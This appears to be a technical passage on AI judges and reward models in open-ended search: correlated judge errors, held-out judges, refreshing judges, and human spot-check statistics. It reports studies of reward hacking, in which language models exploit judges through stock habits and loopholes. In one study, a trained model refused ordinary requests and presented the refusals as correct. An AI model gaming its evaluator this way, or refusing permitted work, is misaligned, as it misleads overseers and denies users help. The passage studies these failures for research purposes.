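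Models' errors also overlap on questions without a fixed answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier work. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong. The human figure also comes from different questions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

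Researchers often express this loss as an effective number of judges. If the errors of any two of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, that number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

A group of judges is worth at most $1/\rho$ independent ones, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the most common choice among 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that above 2.6.

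If the models had erred independently, their majority vote should have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was right 72 percent of the time, about the same as the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because people also disagreed about many of the pairs. Kohli found that standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

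The model of normal errors from earlier gives a sense of what this means for a search. Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 3, three times that of true value, and the search keeps the artifact with the highest average score out of 1,000:

| Judges | Correlation of errors | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 1.4 |
| unlimited | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.6 |
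| 9 | 0 | 2.3 |

Three independent judges would be worth more than an unlimited supply of correlated ones.

However, the average correlation between judges doesn't determine how safe a unanimous filter is. In the example where 2 percent of bad artifacts fool all three judges, the correlation between any two of them is also 0.39. But it would be the same if each pair shared a different flaw and no bad artifact fooled all three. With the same individual pass rates and correlations, a unanimous filter could pass anywhere from none to 2.1 percent of bad artifacts. Finding the actual rate requires counting the bad artifacts that pass every judge.

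### What to vary

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several ways of varying judges that pick the better of two answers. Changing only the training seed did little to make the judges' errors differ. Two judges that differed only in seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Training the judges on different data should help more, as different pretraining did for Eisenstein and colleagues. But dividing one set of human ratings among the judges leaves each with less data. Coste and colleagues gave every reward model all of the data because models trained on less of it perform worse. Judges trained on separate data also inherit the same bias if their raters share one.

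The evidence on model families is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found that judges' errors were slightly less correlated within a family than between families on one dataset, and considerably more correlated on another. Among the strongest models, the choice of company made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each about 92 percent accurate on general comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

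Errors were least correlated between strong and weak models, at 0.07. A panel of six strong and five weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. On comparisons involving safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent for the leading three. Adding judges to make a panel more independent is therefore worthwhile only if they are accurate enough.

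In that study, rewording the question did not make the errors any more independent, whether the prompt asked for the better answer directly or for two ratings to compare. By contrast, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels rating sentiment and toxicity were less biased on average when their members also differed in other design settings, though using more than three judges added little benefit.

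Both studies varied how they asked for essentially the same judgment. Giving each judge different evidence could be more useful. For the robot that must balance a ball on a ramp, one judge could read the task's code, another could watch a recording and a third could check the ball's final position. An error in reading the code would then not directly affect the other two judges. This is harder to arrange for a story, because every judge has only the text.

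### Penalties for unfamiliar artifacts

Since judges are least reliable on artifacts unlike their training data, a search can subtract points for unfamiliarity. The penalty for disagreement does this indirectly, but it fails when all the judges extrapolate in the same way. A more direct version measures the distance $u(x)$ from artifact $x$ to the nearest examples in the judge's training data. If the search also rewards novelty, $\rho(x)$, measured as distance from the archive, the total score is

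$$S(x) + \alpha\,\rho(x) - \lambda\,u(x)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are the weights of the bonus and the penalty. If the archive starts as a copy of the judge's training data, the two distances are equal and the terms partly or wholly cancel. With equal weights, the search gets no reward for novelty at all. The penalty gains the upper hand as the archive grows. An artifact close to recent additions earns little for novelty, yet it may be far from the training data and pay the full penalty, so the search is pushed back toward familiar material.

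Coste and colleagues mention that other researchers use disagreement between models to drive exploration, because it marks areas that a learning system has learned little about. Disagreement can therefore be added to a score as a bonus or subtracted as a penalty, but it can't show whether an unfamiliar artifact is a real discovery or just exploits the judges' errors.

In MAP-Elites, niches soften the conflict because the penalty affects only the competition within a niche, where all the candidates may be about equally far from the training data. An empty niche accepts its first candidate whatever the penalty, unless the search also requires a minimum score. In that case, the most unusual niches may stay empty.

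A penalty for drifting from the original generator, like the one Coste and colleagues used, has a similar drawback. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it doesn't address the reward model's errors directly, and that some drift is desirable when there is good reason to expect improvement. Open-ended search depends on such drift. The penalty is easier to justify for safety, where rejecting an unfamiliar but harmless artifact does less harm than running a dangerous one.

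### A judge kept out of the search

A held-out judge is meant to provide the outside evidence that an ensemble lacks. Researchers periodically have it score a random sample of newly admitted artifacts. If the search judge's scores rise while the held-out judge's scores fall, the search is probably exploiting its judge. But the held-out judge could also be misjudging the new artifacts, so the gap is a reason to inspect them.

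This works only if the two judges have different flaws. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the ensemble detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2 did, a language model not trained on those preferences.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a more serious failure. They used gpt-oss-120b as a held-out judge and trained smaller judges on its ratings. Language models trained against the smaller judges that gave a score immediately ended with nearly perfect scores from their own judge but falling scores from the held-out one, which exposed the exploitation as intended.

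Other small judges reasoned before scoring and had learned from the held-out judge's reasoning. Both scores rose when models were trained against these judges. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the trained models, they found it was refusing ordinary requests and presenting the refusals as correct. Rewriting the held-out judge's instructions to target this trick didn't help. When they trained the small judges without the held-out judge's reasoning, the problem showed up again in the held-out scores, so training on that reasoning may have given the two judges a common weakness. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, chose the same model's creative writing over a much stronger model's about 90 percent of the time.

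A held-out judge also makes errors, and these distort measurements of the errors that an ensemble's members share. Subtracting its score from each member's score puts its error into every difference, where it looks like an error shared by all the members. Afrin and Shihab show that two held-out judges with independent errors can correct for this. In their test, the rankings by two held-out judges had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, whether a search seemed to be improving could therefore depend on which judge scored it.

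Another mistake when using a panel of held-out judges is to count each vote as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 comparisons and tested whether one set of answers was better than another. On one type of question, the difference was significant in 79 percent of samples when they counted all 1,000 votes separately, but in 52 percent when they counted each comparison once.

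A held-out judge is no longer independent once its scores influence what anyone keeps. If a researcher runs 20 equally good searches and publishes the one with the highest held-out score, luck inflates that score, as it does when an archive keeps the best-rated of many near-copies. Stopping each search at its best held-out score has a similar effect. A researcher who repeatedly adjusts the system and keeps whatever raises the held-out score is running a slow search against that judge, and needs fresh evidence to measure the result.

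## Retraining or replacing the judge during the search

A judge ensemble doesn't change during the search, even as the search moves on to artifacts unlike anything the ensemble's members were trained on. Refreshing is meant to fix this by correcting the judge on the generator's current output. In experiments, it has worked best where a trusted test could supply the corrections. It reduced exploitation but didn't end it when the labels imitated human preferences.

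### One refresh, step by step

Suppose that a search for stories has learned to exploit a judge that overrates flattering introductions. With invented numbers, one refresh goes as follows:

1. The researchers pause the search and draw 200 recent stories, 150 that the judge passed and 50 that it refused.
2. Readers label the stories without seeing the judge's verdicts. They reject 60 of the 150 passes, most of which open with flattery, and like 5 of the 50 refusals.
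3. The researchers retrain the judge on the old and new labels together. If the judge is a prompted language model, they can add instructions or examples to its prompt instead. They hold back some of the new labels to test the result.
4. The new judge scores every story in the archive again.
5. The researchers remove the stories that no longer pass and stop breeding from their descendants until someone has checked them.
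6. The search resumes.

The refused stories matter because a judge that gets corrections only on its passes can only become stricter.

The new judge controls what enters the archive, but unless the archive is re-scored, the old false passes stay in it as parents. In the earlier example of errors that breed, they made up half of the archive after 12 generations. Suppose a perfect judge takes over at that point and rejects all their offspring, while the offspring of good artifacts still enter 10 percent of the time. At first, half of the generator's work produces offspring that can't get in. New arrivals take 24 generations to dilute the false passes to less than 10 percent of the archive, or 48 if the new judge still passes 5 percent of their offspring.

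In MAP-Elites, old scores can also keep better work out of the archive. A flattering romance that the old judge scored at 0.99 will keep its niche against a better one that the new judge scores at 0.90, even if the new judge would give the flattering one only 0.40. Removing the flattering romance may leave the niche empty, because the search discarded whatever it replaced. A search that keeps its displaced elites can re-score them with the new judge too and put the best one back.

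The descendants of removed stories need separate attention because the new judge also makes mistakes. Suppose it passes 90 percent of good stories and 20 percent of bad ones. If 90 percent of these descendants are bad, two-thirds of the ones it passes will be bad. Among other stories, of which only 10 percent are bad, about 2 percent of the ones it passes will be bad. A story's ancestry is therefore evidence that the judge can't get from the text. Deleting every descendant would go too far, since some may be good stories that no longer contain the flattery.

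### Corrections from a true test

Quality-diversity researchers often use a surrogate, a fast learned model that stands in for a slow test. *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2021) uses one to search for decks in the card game Hearthstone. Evaluating a 30-card deck takes 200 simulated games. The surrogate predicts the player's average lead in health at the end of a game, which measures the deck's quality. It also predicts the length of the game and the number of cards in hand, which determine the deck's niche.

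The algorithm runs one search inside another. The inner search is ordinary MAP-Elites, using only the surrogate's predictions. When it ends, the outer search plays 200 games with each elite and adds the true results to a permanent archive and to the surrogate's training data. The surrogate then trains again, and the inner search restarts with an empty archive. A deck that the surrogate overrates uses up 200 games, but it can't enter the permanent archive on its predicted score, and the results of those games help correct the surrogate's error.

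The researchers compared this with an offline version, whose surrogate trained once on 10,000 random decks:

| Surrogate | Updated during the search | Niches filled | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 14.4% | 137 |
| neural network | no | 21.6% | 195 |
| linear model | yes | 27.9% | 276 |
| neural network | yes | 31.9% | 339 |

These QD scores come from simulated games, so a surrogate can't inflate them. A simple linear model with updates did better than a neural network without them. But the updates may matter mainly because of the data they add. When Zhang and colleagues reused the finished surrogate from one complete run, unchanged, in another, it beat the surrogate that was updated during the search. The reused surrogate had already trained on decks that a search had chosen, including ones that its earlier versions had misjudged. This approach does require the computation for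 a complete earlier run.

Even the finished surrogate was only roughly accurate. The researchers took the elites from a search that relied on it and tested them in games. Only 3 percent landed in the predicted niche, and 44 percent kept a place in the corrected archive. Better decks that landed in the same niches presumably displaced the rest.

Restarting the inner search also helped, since a version that kept its old inner archive filled fewer niches and had a lower QD score. The researchers attribute this to each fresh start missing different niches, so that several together cover more. Starting with a fresh archive could also help by removing scores from an outdated surrogate, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

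### Reusing old labels

Some searches can't collect new labels at all. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, retrain the judge on its old examples but give more weight to those that resemble what the search now produces. The weight of example $x_i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{p_{\text{search}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{train}}(x_i)}$$

where $p_{\text{search}}$ is the probability that the search would now produce it and $p_{\text{train}}$ is its probability in the original data.

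They tested this by designing superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a critical temperature, with the aim of making that temperature high. They couldn't make the designs in a laboratory, so they treated the predictions of a model fitted to 21,263 known materials as the true critical temperatures. The judges learned only from the 80 percent of those materials with the lowest critical temperatures. The researchers ran six search methods with and without reweighting and checked the designs that each judge rated highest. Reweighting raised the median true temperature of these designs in all six methods, including from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvins in one and from 42.1 to 50.2 in another.

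In the latter method, the search drove the judge's typical error to about 27,000 kelvins without reweighting. Reweighting cut the error to 9,500, which is still absurdly large. In a different method, the judge's error grew from 7.4 to 12.7 kelvins even though the designs improved by 28. A judge's accuracy on the search's current output therefore doesn't by itself show whether the search has benefited, because a more successful search may have reached material that is harder to judge.

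Reweighting can also leave too little to learn from. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest tracking the effective number of examples,

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

and not retraining when it gets too small. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 old examples have a weight of 0.1 and the other 10 have a weight of 50. Then $n_e$ is only 14. Raising each weight to the power 0.2, as they did for the superconductors, brings $n_e$ up to 946, but each relevant example then counts only about 3.5 times as much as an ordinary one.

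*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies a similar correction to language models. It reports that several stages of reweighting and retraining led to a higher final reward than standard training, without additional data. But an archive search often can't calculate the probability that it would produce a given artifact, and reweighting can't correct errors about kinds of artifacts missing from the old data.

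*Cooper* (2025) gives a more recent example, from mathematics training. With a fixed reward model, scores jumped to nearly the maximum of 1 around step 120, while the language model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 58 percent to below 52. When the reward model was updated along with the language model, rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58 percent. In this case too, rules can check the answers.

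### Several rounds of preferences

People have to judge whether a story is good or a task is interesting, because no game or rule can settle it, but they are slow and often disagree. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated labelling with a large gold model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the current language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose the better answer in each pair, and a new small reward model trained on these choices. The language model then trained against this reward model for 6,000 steps.

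In the first round, the gold score rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the KL divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth round despite everything the researchers tried.

In one comparison, training the reward model on the pooled labels from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest labels or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. When the models were small, averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one. With larger models, either averaging the scores or taking the minimum came close to pooling the labels.

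The starting point of each round mattered just as much. Language models that restarted from the original version each round improved steadily. Those that continued from the previous round's version didn't recover from overoptimizing, even with a better judge, partly because long training had left their answers with too little variety. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting partway between the old version and the new one. Models trained this way improved with each round on average, but the worst runs didn't recover.

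An archive keeps many lineages, so it may recover more easily than a single model. But a retrained or replaced judge can only select from what the generator proposes, and proposals descended from candidates the old judge wrongly passed may include few good alternatives.

### Closing one loophole after another

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found a similar limit with much newer models. They trained a language model to reply to patients in counselling conversations, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. As the language model's reward rose, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" reached about 60 percent, and performance on an outside benchmark fell. In a parallel experiment on short stories, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic".

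The researchers had a list of 20 such habits in counselling, so they tried to train them out of the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000 examples. Each pair contrasted a reply free of the listed habits with a reply to the same patient that had at least one. A language model trained against the new reward model exploited it too, mostly in new ways. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test data had risen only from 78.5 to 78.6 percent, so this test did not indicate how well either version would resist exploitation.

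Correcting the reward during training worked better. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent replies with their scores and could propose one new penalty. A smaller model then checked every reply against the current list. The reward became

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - 0.5 \sum_j h_j(x, y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$ to patient $x$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the reply breaks penalty $j$ and 0 otherwise. Late in training, the average benchmark score was 3.84, compared with 3.39 without penalties. The model that wrote the penalties also graded this benchmark, but the advantage was about as large with a different grader, at 4.05 compared with 3.59.

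This method can't stop a trick before it appears. It also didn't eliminate the most common habits, which persisted at low rates. In an archive search, each new penalty would also have to apply to the artifacts already stored.

A patch can fail to stop a trick even when it describes the trick accurately. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to score well under simulated regulations and other written rules. Whenever a model found a loophole, the system added a rule against it and gave no reward to plans that broke the new rule. In five settings that ran for 100 rounds, the highest scores mostly came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating. Many of the later ones used the same mechanism as a patched loophole while complying with the wording of the patch. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that describe how a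 loophole looks instead of what makes it work.

These experiments patched rules rather than a learned judge, and a language model simulated the consequences. One method was closer to an archive search, because it evolved a population of written plans without training the model. It rediscovered 53 percent of the amendments that real regulators had made, compared with 61 percent for reinforcement learning. Many of the loopholes it found stopped working after a few patches, while those found by reinforcement learning lasted longer. Patching may therefore work better against a population search, though the plans from that search were also less realistic to begin with.

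### Learning the wrong lesson

A judge that trains only on the latest tricks may stop detecting older ones. Pooling all the labels, as Wolf and colleagues did, protects against this but makes each round of training longer. Removing items from a list of penalties creates the same risk. Baldo and colleagues drop a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it, so a habit that returns later would have to be discovered again. Keeping the retired penalties for occasional checks of the archive would take little extra work.

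Retraining a judge on correct labels doesn't guarantee that it learns to judge correctly. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a small simulation in which a search looked for the single best point in a ten-dimensional space. A small neural network judged the points and was repeatedly retrained on its 50 most recent examples, each labeled with its true value. The search first moved toward the best point and then drifted away. This was particularly likely when the network was too simple to represent the true values. When such a network fits the latest examples, it can become wrong about other points, and the search then moves to those new errors.

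Gauthier and colleagues argue that an ordinary search causes this by ignoring its own effect on the next version of the judge. Their practical remedy compares the judge's two latest versions and scores an artifact $x$ as

$$r_t(x) + \gamma\,\bigl(r_t(x) - r_{t-1}(x)\bigr)$$

where $r_t$ is the current judge, $r_{t-1}$ is the previous one and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. If retraining lowered an artifact's score from 8 to 6, the judge had probably overrated it and may still do so. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the artifact gets a 5. In a test with a small language model, a version of this correction won 242 comparisons against standard retraining and lost 201, with 374 ties. That is a modest gain, but after re-scoring an archive the two scores are already at hand, and a sharp drop could also help decide which descendants to inspect.

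The judge may also learn the style of the rejected examples instead of what is wrong with them. The ImageNet classifier did this when it began to reject recognizable pictures from the same kind of generator. To prevent this, the newly labeled examples should include good and bad artifacts from the same generator at the same stage of the search. The pairs that Baldo and colleagues built meet this condition, since both replies came from the model in training. Their retrained judge failed anyway, so this precaution isn't enough on its own.

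Those pairs also relied on the old reward model, because the researchers accepted a reply as a good example only if that model had ranked it in the top quarter. A trick missing from their list could have helped a reply reach that quarter, and the new model would then have learned to prefer that trick. This might explain why the later exploits were mostly new, though the experiment doesn't test it. Labelling new examples with the old judge's scores can pass on that judge's errors.

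The same danger arises when the labels come from the model's own progress. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates its reward model with comparisons between a language model's outputs before and after an update. If such a method assumes that the later outputs are better, but the update mainly exploited the judge, retraining would train the judge to prefer outputs that exploit it.

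### When to refresh

The simplest schedule is to retrain or replace the judge at a fixed interval, but doubling the interval can do far more than double the damage. In the example of errors that breed, false passes make up 8 percent of the archive after 5 generations and 35 percent after 10. Exploits also appear at irregular times, as Wang and colleagues found with planted flaws, so an interval that suits one flaw may be wasteful or far too slow for another.

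Researchers can instead refresh the judge when people start to disagree with it about new artifacts. This directly measures how far the judge has drifted from human judgment, but someone has to keep collecting labels between refreshes, and a small sample can show disagreement by chance. Comparing the judge with a held-out judge takes less human labeling, but works only if the two don't share the same flaws.

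Rising disagreement within an ensemble can be detected without labels, but it misses flaws that all the members share. Repetition may reveal some of those flaws. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to favour apologies, and finds that a language model's internal activity is similar across answers that exploit the reward. A sudden rise in this similarity among outputs that newly pass the judge could trigger a refresh, though a long run of legitimate variations on one theme might trigger it too.

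Late detection matters less if the search can return to an earlier state. Restarting from scratch, as in the Hearthstone search, removes every inherited error but discards a lot of work when each good artifact took many generations to find. A search that saves copies of its archive can instead return to the last copy made before agreement fell, re-score it with the new judge and continue.

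## Human spot checks

Even a newly refreshed judge makes mistakes, and a search can admit far more artifacts than people have time to read, so they spot-check a sample. If the sample is random, they can use it to estimate a likely upper limit on the share of false passes among the artifacts it was drawn from. Even if they find no false passes in the sample, any unread artifact could still be one, and the estimate doesn't cover artifacts the search makes later.

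Suppose a search has admitted 5,000 stories since the last check. The researchers decide how many to read and have a computer pick that many at random. Choosing stories by browsing the archive would bias the sample, because people stop at the ones that catch their eye. Readers then label each story without seeing the judge's score. Mixing in some refused stories keeps them from assuming that everything they read has passed.

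Researchers need to sample from all admissions, including elites that have since lost their niches, to measure how often the judge errs, and from the current archive to measure the quality of the collection. The two results can differ a lot, because a story that the judge wrongly passed with a very high score may keep its niche for the rest of the search while good stories in other niches replace one another.

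### How many artifacts to read

If a share $p$ of the listed artifacts are false passes, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is about $(1-p)^n$. After a clean sample, the upper limit on $p$ with 95 percent confidence is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 clean artifacts, $U$ is about 4.9 percent. The rule of three approximates it as $3/n$. If readers find one false pass among the 60, the limit rises to about 7.7 percent.

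The same formula gives the sample needed for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false pass:

| Share of false passes | Artifacts to read |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same limit for audits of a text detector and warns that the limit assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If 5 percent of admissions are false passes, a sample of 60 has a 4.6 percent chance of containing none. If the researchers draw up to five new samples of that size, stopping at the first with no false passes, their chance of finding one rises to 21 percent.

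The paper also warns about artifacts that share ancestors. Shared ancestry doesn't weaken conclusions about the full list if each artifact is drawn from it separately. But if most of the 60 descend from three ancestors, they are much weaker evidence about what another run of the same search would produce.

### Rare and grave failures

A limit of 4.9 percent may be good enough for poems, but it is almost useless for a safety filter. In the earlier selective discovery example, 1 percent of candidates were catastrophic and the filter missed 1 percent of those, so about one candidate in 10,000 was catastrophic and got through. A random sample of 60 admissions would have a 0.6 percent chance of including one. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would require reviewing about 30,000 artifacts and finding no catastrophes, and the search may not have admitted that many. If exactly one of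 10,000 admissions is catastrophic, people have to read 9,500 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

Tests of language models can also miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces something harmful once in 1,000 attempts. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, that model would have a 73 percent chance of a perfect record. The largest test set in the review has 2,100 requests, and a perfect record on it only puts the rate of harmful responses below about one in 700.

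The calculation also assumes that readers recognise the danger and read the programs early enough. A spot check of programs that have already run can find harm only after it has happened. For this kind of failure, random spot checks can show that a filter is bad, but not that it is good enough. Safety therefore depends more on mechanical checks and on tests in isolation before anything runs.

### Why old samples expire

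A sample provides evidence only about the list it came from, and the rate of false passes can change as a long search adds to that list. Suppose that 1 percent of the first 9,000 admissions are false passes, but then the search finds an exploit and the rate rises to 30 percent for the next 1,000. False passes make up 3.9 percent of the whole list, and a random sample of 60 still has a 9 percent chance of containing none. If all 60 came from the latest 1,000, a sample with no false passes would be practically impossible.

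Refreshing the judge also changes which artifacts get in. The old human labels are still correct for the artifacts people read, but those artifacts are no longer a random sample of what the judge passes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing the judge can change the scores of a fixed set of responses. The new judge may not be better, either. Among Qwen3 judges of increasing size, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust gain, and no step between successive MiniMax releases did. A refresh therefore calls for a new human-labeled sample, which has to be separate from the labels used to retrain the judge.

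Researchers need larger samples for repeated checks if they want to be 95 percent confident in all of them together. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error among the checks. With ten checks, each gets 0.5 percent, and researchers need 104 clean artifacts per check, instead of 59, to show that false passes are below 5 percent.

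### Random and targeted samples

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find faults. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 admitted artifacts are false passes, and that ten of these are among the 50 highest-scoring artifacts. A random sample of 50 would contain one false pass on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. Reading the 50 highest-scoring artifacts would find ten, but treating them as a random sample would put the overall share of false passes at 20 percent, ten times the true figure.

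High-scoring artifacts are worth reading because selection favours artifacts that the judge overrates. So are artifacts in the newest niches, which are least like the judge's training data, and artifacts on which an ensemble disagrees. Lineages that grow unusually fast can reveal flaws that all the judges share. In the earlier example of errors that breed, the children of false passes entered the archive five times as often as the children of good artifacts. A real breakthrough can spread just as fast, so someone has to read the common ancestor, and that one reading may settle the status of many descendants.

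*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking research by AI systems with both random audits and audits targeted by signs of risk. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one of them. At lower failure rates, the proposal relies on the targeted audits to find problems early.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of misaligned answers, shows how much the result of a spot check depends on the sample. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, looked for harmful answers. In a blinded sample of 320 answers, it caught 85 percent of those that people considered misaligned. Another rater then read 80 answers from later experiments, including cases near the judge's threshold. The rater confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged and found 20 more misaligned answers, so the judge had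 caught only 41 percent. This audit included borderline cases on purpose, so its figure isn't a better estimate of the overall rate, but it shows where a search could find answers that the judge misses.

A single design can both find faults and estimate their rate if every artifact has a known chance of selection. In the example with 1,000 admissions, people could read all of the top 50 and a random 95 of the other 950. Each of the 95 represents ten artifacts. If the readers find ten false passes in the first group and one in the second, the estimate for the whole list is $10 + 10 \times 1 = 20$, or 2 percent.

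### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Readers can label a few hundred stories, while a model can label every story but makes systematic mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method for combining the two kinds of label, which measures the model's errors on a small trusted sample and adjusts the large-scale result for them.

The search's own filter is no help here, because it gave every artifact in the archive the same verdict. A held-out judge can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search has admitted 10,000 stories. Readers label a random 200 of them, and the held-out judge labels all 10,000. On the 9,800 that nobody reads, the judge accepts 80 percent. These are the results for the other 200:

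| | Readers accept | Readers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out judge accepts | 132 | 32 |
| Held-out judge rejects | 4 | 32 |

The judge accepts 164 of these stories (82 percent) and the readers accept 136 (68 percent), so the judge is 14 points too generous. Subtracting 14 from 80 gives an estimate of 66 percent. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write this as

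$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j\right)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the judge's acceptance rate on the unread stories and $m$ is the number of stories that people read. $\hat{Y}_j$ is 1 if the judge accepts story $j$, $Y_j$ is 1 if the readers do, and each is otherwise 0. Their formula for the variance comes to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - b^2}{m}$$

where $p$ is the judge's true acceptance rate, $n$ is the number of unread stories, $d$ is how often judge and readers disagree, and $b$ is the judge's average excess. With $p = 0.8$, $n = 9{,}800$, $d = 0.18$, $b = 0.14$ and $m = 200$, the 95 percent margin is 5.6 points. Other methods give these results with the same data:

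| Method | Good stories | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out judge alone | 80% | ±0.8 |
| Readers alone | 68% | ±6.5 |
| Correction by error rates | 64% | ±9.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 66% | ±5.6 |
| The same, with a tuned weight | 67% | ±5.3 |

Using the judge alone gives the most precise estimate, but that estimate is wrong. Correction by error rates (the Rogan–Gladen method) estimates how often the judge accepts good stories and how often it accepts bad ones, then uses those two rates and the judge's overall acceptance rate to calculate the share of stories that are good. Here it does worse than ignoring the judge, because the judge accepts half of the bad stories. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this method in large samples.

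The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which chooses how much weight to give the judge. The weight is 0.68 in the example, and it would approach zero for a judge whose verdicts were unrelated to the readers'. The gain over using the readers alone is modest, equivalent to roughly 90 extra labels. It can disappear when there are very few labels, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labelled items. The margins also rely on a normal approximation. When false passes are very rare, that approximation is poor and the limit for clean samples is safer.

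The standard method requires a random sample of labels, so it doesn't work if people label only the artifacts that looked most suspicious. Extensions exist for labels chosen as the data come in, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), but they have to account for how the labels were chosen.

Reusing error rates from an earlier check would save labelling, but it can overestimate the share of good proposals if the search has since learned to exploit the judge. Suppose that a judge once accepted 90 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones, and that it now accepts 69 percent of everything. The old rates imply that 70 percent of proposals are good. If the judge now accepts half of the bad proposals and still accepts 90 percent of the good ones, the true figure is 47.5 percent.

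*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found large shifts of this kind without any search. It scored a judge by adding the share of right answers it accepts to the share of wrong answers it rejects, then subtracting 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a random one scores 0. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when judging one small model's answers and 0.18 when judging another's. Applying the judge's error rates for one model to both can even reverse which model appears better.

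### Checking what the filter refused

Reviewers can't learn which refused artifacts people would have valued by spot-checking only the admitted ones. The search has to keep the refused artifacts, or at least a random share of them, so that reviewers can check those too.

Good proposals can be very hard to find among a filter's refusals, even when the filter refuses a large share of them. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 proposals are good, and that the filter refuses half of the good ones and 95 percent of the bad ones. It refuses 9,455 proposals, of which only 50 are good, so a random sample of 100 refusals has a 59 percent chance of containing no good proposal. Reviewers are more likely to find good proposals among refusals that scored just below the pass mark or that a held-out judge rates highly.

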